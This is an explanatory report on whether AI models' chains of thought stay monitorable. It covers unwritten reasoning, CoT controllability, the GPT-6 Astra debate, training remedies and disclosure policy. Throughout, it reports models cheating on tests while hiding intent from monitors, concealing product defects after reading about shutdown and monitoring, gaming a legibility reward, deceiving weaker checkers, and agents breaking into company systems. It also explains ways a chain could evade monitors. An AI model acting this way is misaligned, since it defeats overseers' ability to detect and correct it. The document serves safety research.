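Readable text is poor evidence of faithfulness. Despite its strange vocabulary, o3 often wrote openly about its intention to misbehave, while the obfuscated chains in Baker and colleagues' experiment looked like sensible reasoning about code. A chain with no sign of misbehaviour can come from a model that isn't misbehaving or from one that has learned to omit its intentions.

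The same ambiguity affects newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Better behaviour would leave less incriminating information to include, but would not by itself make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

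Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model tends to give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It relies on the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview's chain of thought does not legibly discuss a subject, the model has probably not reasoned about that subject in a long series of steps. How much protection this offers depends on what a model can work out without writing anything down.

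## How much reasoning can models do without writing it down?

A model that can add the eight primes below 20 in its activations can answer 77 with a token or two, while one that has to write out every running total may need fifty. But when a model answers directly, an overseer can read only the answer.

The saving also applies to training. If the model learned to do the same work in 6,000 tokens per rollout instead of 10,000, a training step of 82 million tokens would shrink to about 49 million. The effect on oversight depends on which text disappears. An overseer loses little if the model skips a fifth check of the same sum, but may lose a lot if the model makes a decision in its activations without writing it down.

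Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting tokens, so they measure two abilities instead. The first is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. If this is high, the model may not need to write the step that a monitor is looking for. The second is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should or should not contain. A highly controllable model may be able to leave something out of a chain that it does write.

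### Measuring unwritten reasoning

To measure no-CoT capability, researchers switch off a model's reasoning or make it answer immediately, and count the problems it still solves. They often report the result as a time horizon, which is the length of problem, in minutes of skilled human work, that the model solves half the time. A common way to find it is to fit the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

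where p(t) is the success rate on problems that take people t minutes, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. If a model solves 90% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 10% of sixteen-minute problems, then h is 4 minutes and β is about 1.6.

A model can sometimes solve problems beyond its horizon without writing anything. With the same β, a model with a horizon of 30 minutes would still solve about 10% of two-hour problems this way. An overseer who treated 30 minutes as the limit would underestimate how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

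The time a person needs to solve a problem is also only a rough guide to the computation inside the network. A Transformer can do many computations in parallel for each token, but only a limited number in sequence. A problem may take a person half an hour because it involves recalling many facts, which a network might do all at once, or because it has many steps that each depend on the one before. A long time horizon in mathematics therefore does not show that a model could prepare an equally long plan without writing it down.

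### In March 2026, models could hardly control their chains

Korbak (2025), an OpenAI researcher, said in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that monitoring works because transformers have to write out difficult reasoning and because models struggle to keep information out of their chains of thought even when told to.

In March 2026, OpenAI measured the second ability with CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks introduced in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains that follow the instruction.

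OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models' controllability scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it, so the low scores were not due to misunderstanding. Larger open models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, though the gain tapered off. More thinking and more RL lowered the score. When a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went through RL on mathematics, its controllability fell more than tenfold.

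Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised the scores, but most of the improvement disappeared on new kinds of instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

OpenAI considered this good news, since a model that cannot keep a keyword out of its chain of thought on request may also be unable to keep a plan out of it. But following a rule about lowercase letters is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, and OpenAI did not test models that were pursuing bad goals. It also did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it proposed using them as an early warning.

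Some of the decline with longer reasoning could occur simply because longer chains have more chances to fail. If every sentence has to follow the instruction and the model manages this 99% of the time, a 20-sentence chain succeeds 82% of the time and a 200-sentence chain 13%. A fair comparison between models therefore needs chains of similar length.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made such a comparison in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. These are the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

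| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The underlying change may have been more gradual than it appears from these scores. If a chain of this length has 50 sentences and a single slip counts as failure, the three scores correspond to slips in about 8%, 4% and 1% of sentences. But the score for the whole chain matters more for oversight, because a single revealing sentence can be enough for a monitor.

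Tomek Korbak reported that controllability rose over the course of Astra's RL, reversing the trend seen in OpenAI's earlier models. Across several generations of models, controllability was strongly correlated with how capable the models were without chain-of-thought.

There are limits to how far the March result about RL generalises, because the Olmo model trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style earned nothing. Frontier models also learn from tasks in which they talk to people, cooperate with other AI systems and use tools. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that models increasingly mix their reasoning with such communication, much of which developers have to supervise. Models that learn to follow instructions in their messages could plausibly do the same in their chain of thought.

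Astra's chains also became less useful to monitors. OpenAI tested a monitor that read only the chain of thought, another that read only the model's actions and outputs, and a third that read everything, which is how it monitors the released model. The monitor that read only the chain caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. The decline was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, secret side tasks and health questions, while on some tests the chain remained almost perfectly monitorable.

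Astra's shorter chains explain part of the decline, since OpenAI had already found that longer chains are easier to monitor. Korbak also stressed that monitors reading both the chain and the actions still worked reliably in practice.

Astra sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests where OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is too optimistic. A chain of thought could help with a harmful task by recording innocuous details and leaving out their purpose.

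The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on mathematics problems without a chain-of-thought and found it by far the best of OpenAI's models at solving them this way. Mowshowitz interpreted the result as a time horizon of about 30 minutes, but would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general capability. AISI had little time for the test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, in which case memory would account for part of the result.

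### Latent reasoning

Astra's results raised the question of whether OpenAI had changed how the model computes. In an ordinary Transformer, written tokens carry little information from one stage of a calculation to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it might be 4,096 16-bit numbers, or about 65,000 bits. A model cannot use all of that capacity, but passing activations along directly could still preserve far more information than a token does. Reasoning done in activations instead of written tokens is called latent reasoning.

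Xie and colleagues combine latent and written reasoning because earlier latent methods compressed every part of a chain alike, including steps that had to stay exact. A small decoder drafts the next few steps, and a gate gives each one a confidence score. The system accepts the drafted steps in order, stopping before the first one that scores below a threshold. It compresses the accepted steps into a single vector, which the main model reads in place of the words. If the system accepts no steps, the main model writes the next step as usual. A final stage of GRPO rewards correct answers that needed fewer written tokens.

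On Llama-3.2-1B, this shortened the written reasoning by 58.4% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Computation presumably fell by less, because drafting and compressing also take work. The model's chains on simple school problems were short to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about chains of 10,000 tokens.

Accuracy depended heavily on which text was compressed. On a harder set of school problems, Qwen3-4B scored 54.7% with ordinary written reasoning. When Xie and colleagues compressed arbitrary passages into vectors, it scored 17.3%, but when they kept the numbers in writing, it scored 51.8%. The compressed vectors preserve the general direction of an argument better than exact values.

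This could make oversight harder. In the sum of the primes, the totals 17, 28, 41 and 58 would probably stay in the text, while a remark such as "leave out 1, because it is not prime" could disappear into a vector. A reader could then check the arithmetic but not why the model chose the numbers it added. Remarks about a user, a grader or a hint are also mostly words, so they could disappear too.

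### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth keeps the ordinary written chain but lets the model do more work before each token. The model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times, which is why researchers also call this design a looped Transformer. Consider a model with 60 layers that runs the middle 40 twice. Each token then goes through

10 + 2 × 40 + 10 = 100 layers,

although the model has no more parameters than before.

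To see why this saves tokens, imagine that each addition takes 20 layers. The ordinary model can do three additions before it has to write something, and the looped model can do five. Adding eight primes takes seven additions, so the ordinary model needs to write two intermediate totals and the looped model needs only one. If each total takes ten tokens to write and the answer takes one, the costs are:

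| | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 21 | 11 |
| Layers per token | 60 | 100 |
| Total layer computations | 1,260 | 1,100 |

The number of tokens falls by almost half, but total computation falls by only 13% because each token takes more computation. An overseer sees one intermediate total instead of two.

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026; translated by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn) traces the idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent open models such as ByteDance's Ouro.

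A fixed number of loops limits how much a model can reason between tokens, because it still has to write a token at the end of each pass. If a model instead passes vectors from one position to the next without writing anything, it could in principle reason indefinitely without producing any text to read. Many AI safety researchers call this "neuralese" and regard it as much more dangerous than a few extra loops.

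### Was the architecture to blame?

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that the technique would hide some of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt noted that the recurrence seemed limited, but worried mainly that OpenAI would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations.

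Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A developer could get a similar increase by adding layers, so Astra still has to write out long calculations. Some of the critics said they were relieved. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. In the European Union, a code of practice now provides for such reports to go to the AI Office.

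OpenAI attributes Astra's decline in monitorability mainly to its greater capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three causes: the boundary between private reasoning and supervised communication has blurred, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. Korbak wrote that OpenAI did not believe the decline came from the architecture or from direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

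Raschka also doubts that looping made the chains shorter. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the article, stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less reasoning. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable. Making fewer mistakes is a good explanation of why Astra uses fewer tokens, but it doesn't explain why Astra follows instructions about its chain so much better, or why it solves so much more when it writes no chain.

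Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline but thinks the decline is too big for capability to be the only cause. Earlier trends pointed to a smaller decline, and Mowshowitz knows of nobody who predicted one this large. The reversal in how RL affects controllability also suggests that something in the training changed. Possible causes include a larger effect from recurrent depth than OpenAI believes, pre-training text that describes how developers monitor chains of thought, and an unnoticed error that let graders reward or penalise the chains, as happened at Anthropic.

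Mowshowitz also notes that the decline was largest on tasks where a model might have a reason not to reveal its thinking, such as destructive actions and health advice. That pattern would fit a model that had learned to avoid writing certain things, or a more capable model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning on those tasks. OpenAI's comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

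Neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter. A trend based on a few models is weak evidence about the next one, and the effect of doubling the depth is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much an extra pass helps Astra. The clearest test would be to compare the no-CoT capability of two models that are identical except that one is trained with loops. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the outlook for monitoring is worse if OpenAI is right. Developers can remove a loop or correct a faulty grader, but none of them wants to make its next model less capable.

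### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI's explanation implies that unwritten reasoning should improve along with pre-training. A standard measure of pre-training progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the actual tokens in a text of T tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

perplexity = 2^((1/T) · Σ log₂(1/qₜ)).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average in the exponent is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards.

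Predicting text more accurately can require unwritten reasoning because people leave out steps when they write. If a text says "the primes below 20 add up to", a good predictor should give 77 a high probability, and it has to compute the sum before writing anything. Pre-training directly rewards this unwritten reasoning, but RL on long chains of thought does not, because the model can write out the steps.

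*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) examined the separate stages of model development, using no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improved no-CoT reasoning. RL and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

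The finding about RL replaces OpenAI's more reassuring finding from March, at least for some kinds of training. The finding about model-generated data suggests that a new model may learn this skill from an older model's transcripts, much as GPT-5 may have picked up some of o3's vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and one that can keep a word out of its chain of thought on request may never do so unprompted. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The study also confirms one of the critics' points, that architecture can increase unwritten reasoning, though it had little effect in Astra.

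### How fast is this changing?

OpenAI's perplexity figures offer one possible answer to Mowshowitz's objection that the decline was off trend. The company published measurements for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls as much in roughly six months as it did between GPT-3.5 and February 2026.

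If unwritten reasoning follows perplexity, we would expect a sudden jump in 2026. Astra could be far above the trend over time and still be close to the trend against perplexity. However, the recent slope depends on only a few models. All the measurements also come from one company's code, so progress on other kinds of text might look different.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the relationship more widely. It found that base models with lower perplexity consistently led to finished models with greater no-CoT capability, and that architectural changes could add to the effect. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post that may contain errors, gives some of the numbers. They include a check on 25 open models and an estimate that an internal OpenAI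 model can do tasks that take people about 25 minutes without visible reasoning. The uncertainty runs from 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continued, models could do hour-long tasks this way by 2027.

The summary also reports that OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which pulled the line towards Astra and made the model look normal. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra's capability without chain-of-thought was about 6.6 standard deviations higher than expected from its perplexity on one benchmark. The later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations higher than expected on another.

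These figures favour Mowshowitz's view that something besides better pre-training contributed, and recurrent depth is an obvious candidate. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard deviation is small when earlier models lie close to a line, so a slight error in the slope can put a much better model many standard deviations from the prediction. Astra also differs from its predecessors in more than its architecture, so the gap does not show which difference caused it.

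Comparisons with other developers are incomplete. Mowshowitz concludes from published controllability scores that Claude models used to have much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models, and that Astra has now caught up. AISI's comparison of no-CoT capability in the Astra system card did not include Claude or Gemini. Claude is also hard for outsiders to test because some versions write out reasoning even when asked not to. According to Barlark, draganover excluded any Claude model that did this on more than 10% of questions and marked such answers wrong for the rest, which would make Claude's scores too low, if anything.

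AISI has evidence from several developers' models, which it tests before release. In May 2026, it warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to Barlark's summary of the post, a developer that wanted to stop the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably have to stop improving perplexity, and so give up one of the main sources of progress in AI. Even that might not be enough, because extra loops or other architectural changes could still let a model do more computation before it writes its next word.

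## Can training keep reasoning readable and faithful, and at what price?

Developers cannot easily stop more capable models from reasoning without writing it down, but they may be able to train those models to write their reasoning out. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward kept R1's chain of thought in one language but did not make it a better guide to the answer. More ambitious methods reward informative chains, teach good reasoning before RLVR begins, or train models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. All of them face the objection that rewarding text may produce text that only looks informative. The alternative is to apply no reward to the chain.

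### Rewarding chains that predict the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the chain in addition to the prompt reduces uncertainty about the output.

Suppose a model solves a programming task with a general program half the time, and otherwise with a program that only returns the values the tests expect. Someone who has seen only the prompt has 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind the model will write. If every chain reads "I'll write the function now", it removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0. If each chain describes a plan that the model follows 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

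Anwar and colleagues estimate this from the group of rollouts that GRPO already generates. The model calculates how probable each output is after its own chain and after every other chain for the same prompt:

reward = (1/L) · [log P(output | own chain) − log(average of P(output | chain) over the group)],

where L is the number of tokens in the output and every probability also depends on the prompt. Let two chains in a group of four plan a general program and two plan a cheat, and treat each kind of program as a single output. A cheating program has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5 on average. Before the division by L, its reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. If the four chains were interchangeable, it would be 0.

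The formula doesn't refer to cheating, so developers need no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor that the model could learn to evade. They also need no extra rollouts, although a group of 16 requires 16 × 16 = 256 probability calculations.

With this reward alone, a model could invent a private code in which "I'll write a general program" comes to announce a cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain can move from those of the starting model. They measure the change with the χ² divergence,

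Σ (p − q)²/q, summed over the possible outputs,

where q is the starting model's probability and p is the current one. If that sentence used to precede a cheat 10% of the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.8²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 = 7.1. The limits in their experiments ranged from 0.4 to 1. The model can still learn to write different chains, which may lead to different behaviour.

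### Repairing damaged chains

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first made three models harder to monitor. For one, they trained gpt-oss-120b to answer science questions briefly, which cut its median chain length from 681 tokens to 230. On GPQA Diamond, the chains' combined score on the coverage and legibility scales of Emmons and colleagues fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained this model with the information reward.

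| Test | Accuracy: original → compressed → repaired | Lost monitorability recovered | Token saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% | 42% | 82% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% | 24% | 73% |

In one AIME problem, the compressed model applied a general rule and counted ten solutions to an equation. The repaired model listed the solutions and found nine, because the interval excluded its endpoints. This changed the final answer from 150 to the correct 149.

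The repair recovered part of what compression had removed and used up about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens saved. But a simple reward for every extra token was competitive here, so these results may mostly reflect longer chains having room for more steps. The repair also needed the limit on changed outputs. Without it, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and the average chain grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens.

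Length does not explain the other two experiments as easily. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests while fooling a monitor that read its chain of thought. In the other, gpt-oss-120b answered customers' questions about products. Invented documents in its training data had taught it to conceal defects, and further documents described a threat of shutdown and a monitor that read chains of thought. None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning, but the model began to leave its intentions out of its chains.

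| Model | Misbehaves | Monitor catches | Misbehaves and escapes | Tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, damaged | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% | 53 |
| After the information reward | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% | 237 |
| After a reward for length | 64.4% | 3.9% | 62% | 233 |
| Customer support, damaged | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% | 124 |
| After the information reward | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% | 122 |
| After a reward for length | 15.8% | 38.8% | 10% | 374 |

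The fourth column is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed. For customer support, the rates cover only cases where the product had a defect, and the model trained for length looks better than it was because it refused to answer two thirds of the time.

The programming model also wrote correct programs in 48.6% of cases, up from 11.2%. Most of the improvement came from new behaviour. The model shifted towards chains that had always led it to write correct code, and gave up many of the cheats instead of disclosing them. When it did cheat, the monitor still missed 63% of cases. The monitor rarely flagged honest programs, but its score on OpenAI's g-mean² scale is about 0.374 × 0.961 = 0.36, not far above the 0.25 of a coin flip. The customer-support result is better and required no extra tokens, but before the damage the model had denied defects in only 0.7% of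 cases.

The method can also help undamaged models. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a monitor's average accuracy in predicting safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model's chains of thought also became about a tenth shorter.

Anwar and colleagues also ran OpenAI's tests of CoT controllability on the compressed models. Compression raised the length-adjusted score from 3.2% to 6.1%, and the repaired model scored 7.0%. The repair made the chains more informative by default but did not remove the model's extra ability to control them on request.

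### Can a model game the information reward?

A chain can predict an output in detail and still omit what an overseer wants to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, divides the information in two:

information about the output = information about the property of interest + information about everything else.

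The paper proves that a chain must contain some information about the output to help a monitor, but that having such information does not guarantee that it helps. For example, a chain that specifies variable names and comment wording makes a program much easier to predict, even if the chain contains no hint that the program cheats.

A cruder trick is to copy the answer into the chain. This gets no reward when the other chains predict the answer equally well, so if four chains all make 77 certain, each gets zero. For the same reason, a full derivation of 77 gets the same reward as a chain that contains only the number. In the three repair experiments, removing copied answers from the chains hardly changed the monitorability scores.

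To test what happens when a model knows how the reward works, the earlier paper trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a prompt explaining that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. By the end, 55% of the chains contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of attempts, including one where the chain said that an exact match "yields high MI". The estimated information rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. The paper does not consider the rise meaningful and treats the effect as minor, but one would expect this pattern from text that only looks more informative. The damage was small, and the run lasted only 500 steps.

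The same paper added the information reward to RLVR when the reward also depended on a monitor's verdict. This largely prevented obfuscation in programming and mathematics. In a task where the model translated theorems into a formal language, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In the programming task, the final coverage score was 2.6 with the information reward and 1.7 without it. Legibility was almost perfect in both cases, so checking legibility alone would not have revealed the obfuscation.

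The limit on changed outputs does not protect against a code the starting model already uses. If a model like o3 already uses "watchers" to mean its graders, the limit preserves that meaning, and the word is scored as informative because the model itself calculates the probabilities. Nobody has yet shown that the gains last through long additional training or determined attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents would also take a lot of compute, because it would require comparing alternative continuations of tasks with many steps.

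### Teaching good reasoning before RLVR

Yu and colleagues, who introduced the CIR and SR scores, tried to improve reasoning before RLVR. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, such as rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudokus. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. The researchers fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning alone, without the answers, and then ran RLVR as usual.

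| Teaching examples | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. On the grid task, the model now wrote out each intermediate grid instead of only a vague plan. Cutting the chain short now changed the model's answers, so the rise in CIR is evidence that it learned more than a style of presentation.

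This remedy had very minor drawbacks, but it depended on a stronger model to supply the examples. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy. It can get examples from people or an older model, but the new model may inherit the older one's odd vocabulary or omissions. Fine-tuning on readable examples can also reduce accuracy at first, as it did for R1.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version without examples, which added one of the scores to the reward for a correct answer:

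reward = correctness + SR, or reward = correctness + CIR.

Training on either SR or CIR generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both scores require a modest amount of extra computation. SR needs two answers from a second model for each rollout. To calculate CIR, Yu and colleagues cut the chain after each tenth of its length instead of at every token.

Both rewards can be gamed. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model could then answer from the chain alone. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question. The scores still improved, so most of the benefit was evidently real. SR also doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer with a clear chain gets a total reward of 1 (0 for correctness plus 1 for SR), the same as a correct answer with a vague chain. On tasks the model could rarely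 solve, adding SR made the chains more concrete but did not reliably improve accuracy.

CIR has a different weakness. It is high when the answer becomes likely only near the end of the chain, so a model that could already answer 77 earlier could in principle raise its score by learning to keep that answer's probability low until the last line. The experiments used small models and short training, so they do not rule this out for a more capable model.

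### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The SR score grew out of earlier work at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller model to judge whether the solutions were correct. The strong model earned reward for getting the small model to accept correct solutions when playing a "helpful" role and wrong solutions when playing a "sneaky" role. The small model then learned from both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

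For the sum of the first eight primes, a helpful solution might list all eight with a running total, while a sneaky one might argue plausibly that 2 does not count and arrive at 75. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became better at judging the helpful ones and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method was also less accurate than training for correct answers alone.

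The sneaky role addresses the objection about superficial text more directly than any other remedy here, because the checker is trained on text designed to deceive it. However, the method also produces a model that is good at such deception, which a developer would have to keep out of use. The method also tests only whether a solution is correct, so a flawless derivation would pass even if the model had copied the answer from a hint.

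This approach now suits the explanation in a model's answer better than its private chain of thought. A developer can train the explanation to be easy to check while leaving the chain alone. Yu and colleagues apply the approach to the chain itself. They keep the outside checker but have no sneaky opponent to expose its weaknesses.

### Keeping rewards off the chain

One remedy, which takes no extra tokens, is to train without rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought. OpenAI describes the chain under such training as a private space where the model is not penalized for any thought. But the developer gives up control over the wording, which can drift as o3's did, and may have to hide the raw chain from users.

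Rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee an informative chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* includes a training run on hard mathematics problems that rewarded only the final answer, using a checker that mistakenly accepted any negative number. The model came to write chains that looked like honest solutions, followed by a negative number, and a monitor's accuracy fell sharply.

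Rewards on the answer can also affect the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues cite research by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which obfuscation learned from such rewards carried over to tasks outside the training set.

When this happens because the chain's tokens share the answer's advantage, developers can prevent it by giving the chain and the answer separate advantages, so that a penalty on the answer doesn't apply to the chain's tokens. Anwar and colleagues already separate their training signals this way. Their information reward changes only how the model writes its chains, and their limit on changed outputs affects only what the model writes after the chain.

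Developers need two models to prevent spillover through shared weights, one to reason and another to read the reasoning and write the answer. Drori and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of separation and found a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training. However, the developer has to train and run a second model, which may learn to leave unwelcome facts out of the answer. Those facts would be hidden from a user who sees only the answer, though an overseer could still find them in the chain.

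Neither separation can protect the reasoning from a faulty checker, because the reasoning model still has to learn which answers are correct. These remedies also don't reduce what a model can work out in its activations. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests a research programme to address that problem by designing models that do more of their thinking in text while remaining competitive with those that do it internally.

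### Who would pay?

Extra training is a one-time cost, but longer chains cost money every time the model runs. The repaired model in the compression experiment wrote about 80 more tokens per question than the compressed one. Over a billion questions, that adds up to 80 billion tokens, about as many as the 1,000-step example training run generated. Reasoning at length with a smaller model would also use more compute. Customers would notice the higher price or longer wait, while much of the benefit would go to people an undetected failure might otherwise have harmed.

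This gives each company a reason to let others go first. Mowshowitz thought Pachocki replied so quickly to reports about GPT-6 Astra's architecture partly to prevent a race to the bottom, in which competitors would give up monitorability because they believed OpenAI had. In Mowshowitz's summary of *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI is prepared to hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but Pachocki thinks enforcing formal safety standards requires international coordination.

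The companies' public statements differ in how much they commit anyone to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but that phrase does not specify how monitorable a model must be. Anthropic's 0.1% target for RL episodes in which graders can read the chain is more specific, and outsiders could verify it if they had access to the training records. However, it limits one cause of damage without setting a standard for the result. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes monitoring as a useful layer of defence that works best against harms requiring complex reasoning, but it places no obligations on companies.

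Some researchers have proposed more exact disclosure standards. Redwood Research wants companies to report how much successive computation their models can do between pieces of readable text, an amount that recurrent depth increases. It also wants them to disclose whether their AI agents exchange activations or store shared memories as activations, and how well their models perform without a chain of thought. The reports would cover unreleased prototypes near the frontier, since a company may rely on these for its own research long before releasing them. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

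Governments could go beyond the reports already provided for in the European Union's code of practice by requiring broader disclosure or refusing to buy models that fall below a minimum level of monitorability. Events in 2026 strengthened the case for legal duties. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. It opens with OpenAI agents that spent several days breaking into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such an incident, a faithful chain of thought could help investigators distinguish a mistake from a plan.

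A minimum score would be hard to write into law, however. The leading companies do not define legibility in the same way, and they would probably optimize for any score with legal force. A company could meet a coverage requirement by training directly on the coverage score, which would put the kind of pressure on the chain that can make it misleading. Strict rules in one country might also move research to another. Overseers can examine a system's actions and outputs as well as its chain of thought, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out, so a law that required long chains could raise costs without improving oversight.

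These objections are much weaker against a duty to report. A company gains little by training for one test if it has to publish the results of several different ones, along with any reward or grader that had access to the chain of thought. Disclosure would also let outsiders check whether monitorability fell after a change in training, which they can now do only when a company volunteers the details. But disclosure would not cover the cost of the extra tokens, and a company could accurately report a decline every year without trying to stop it.
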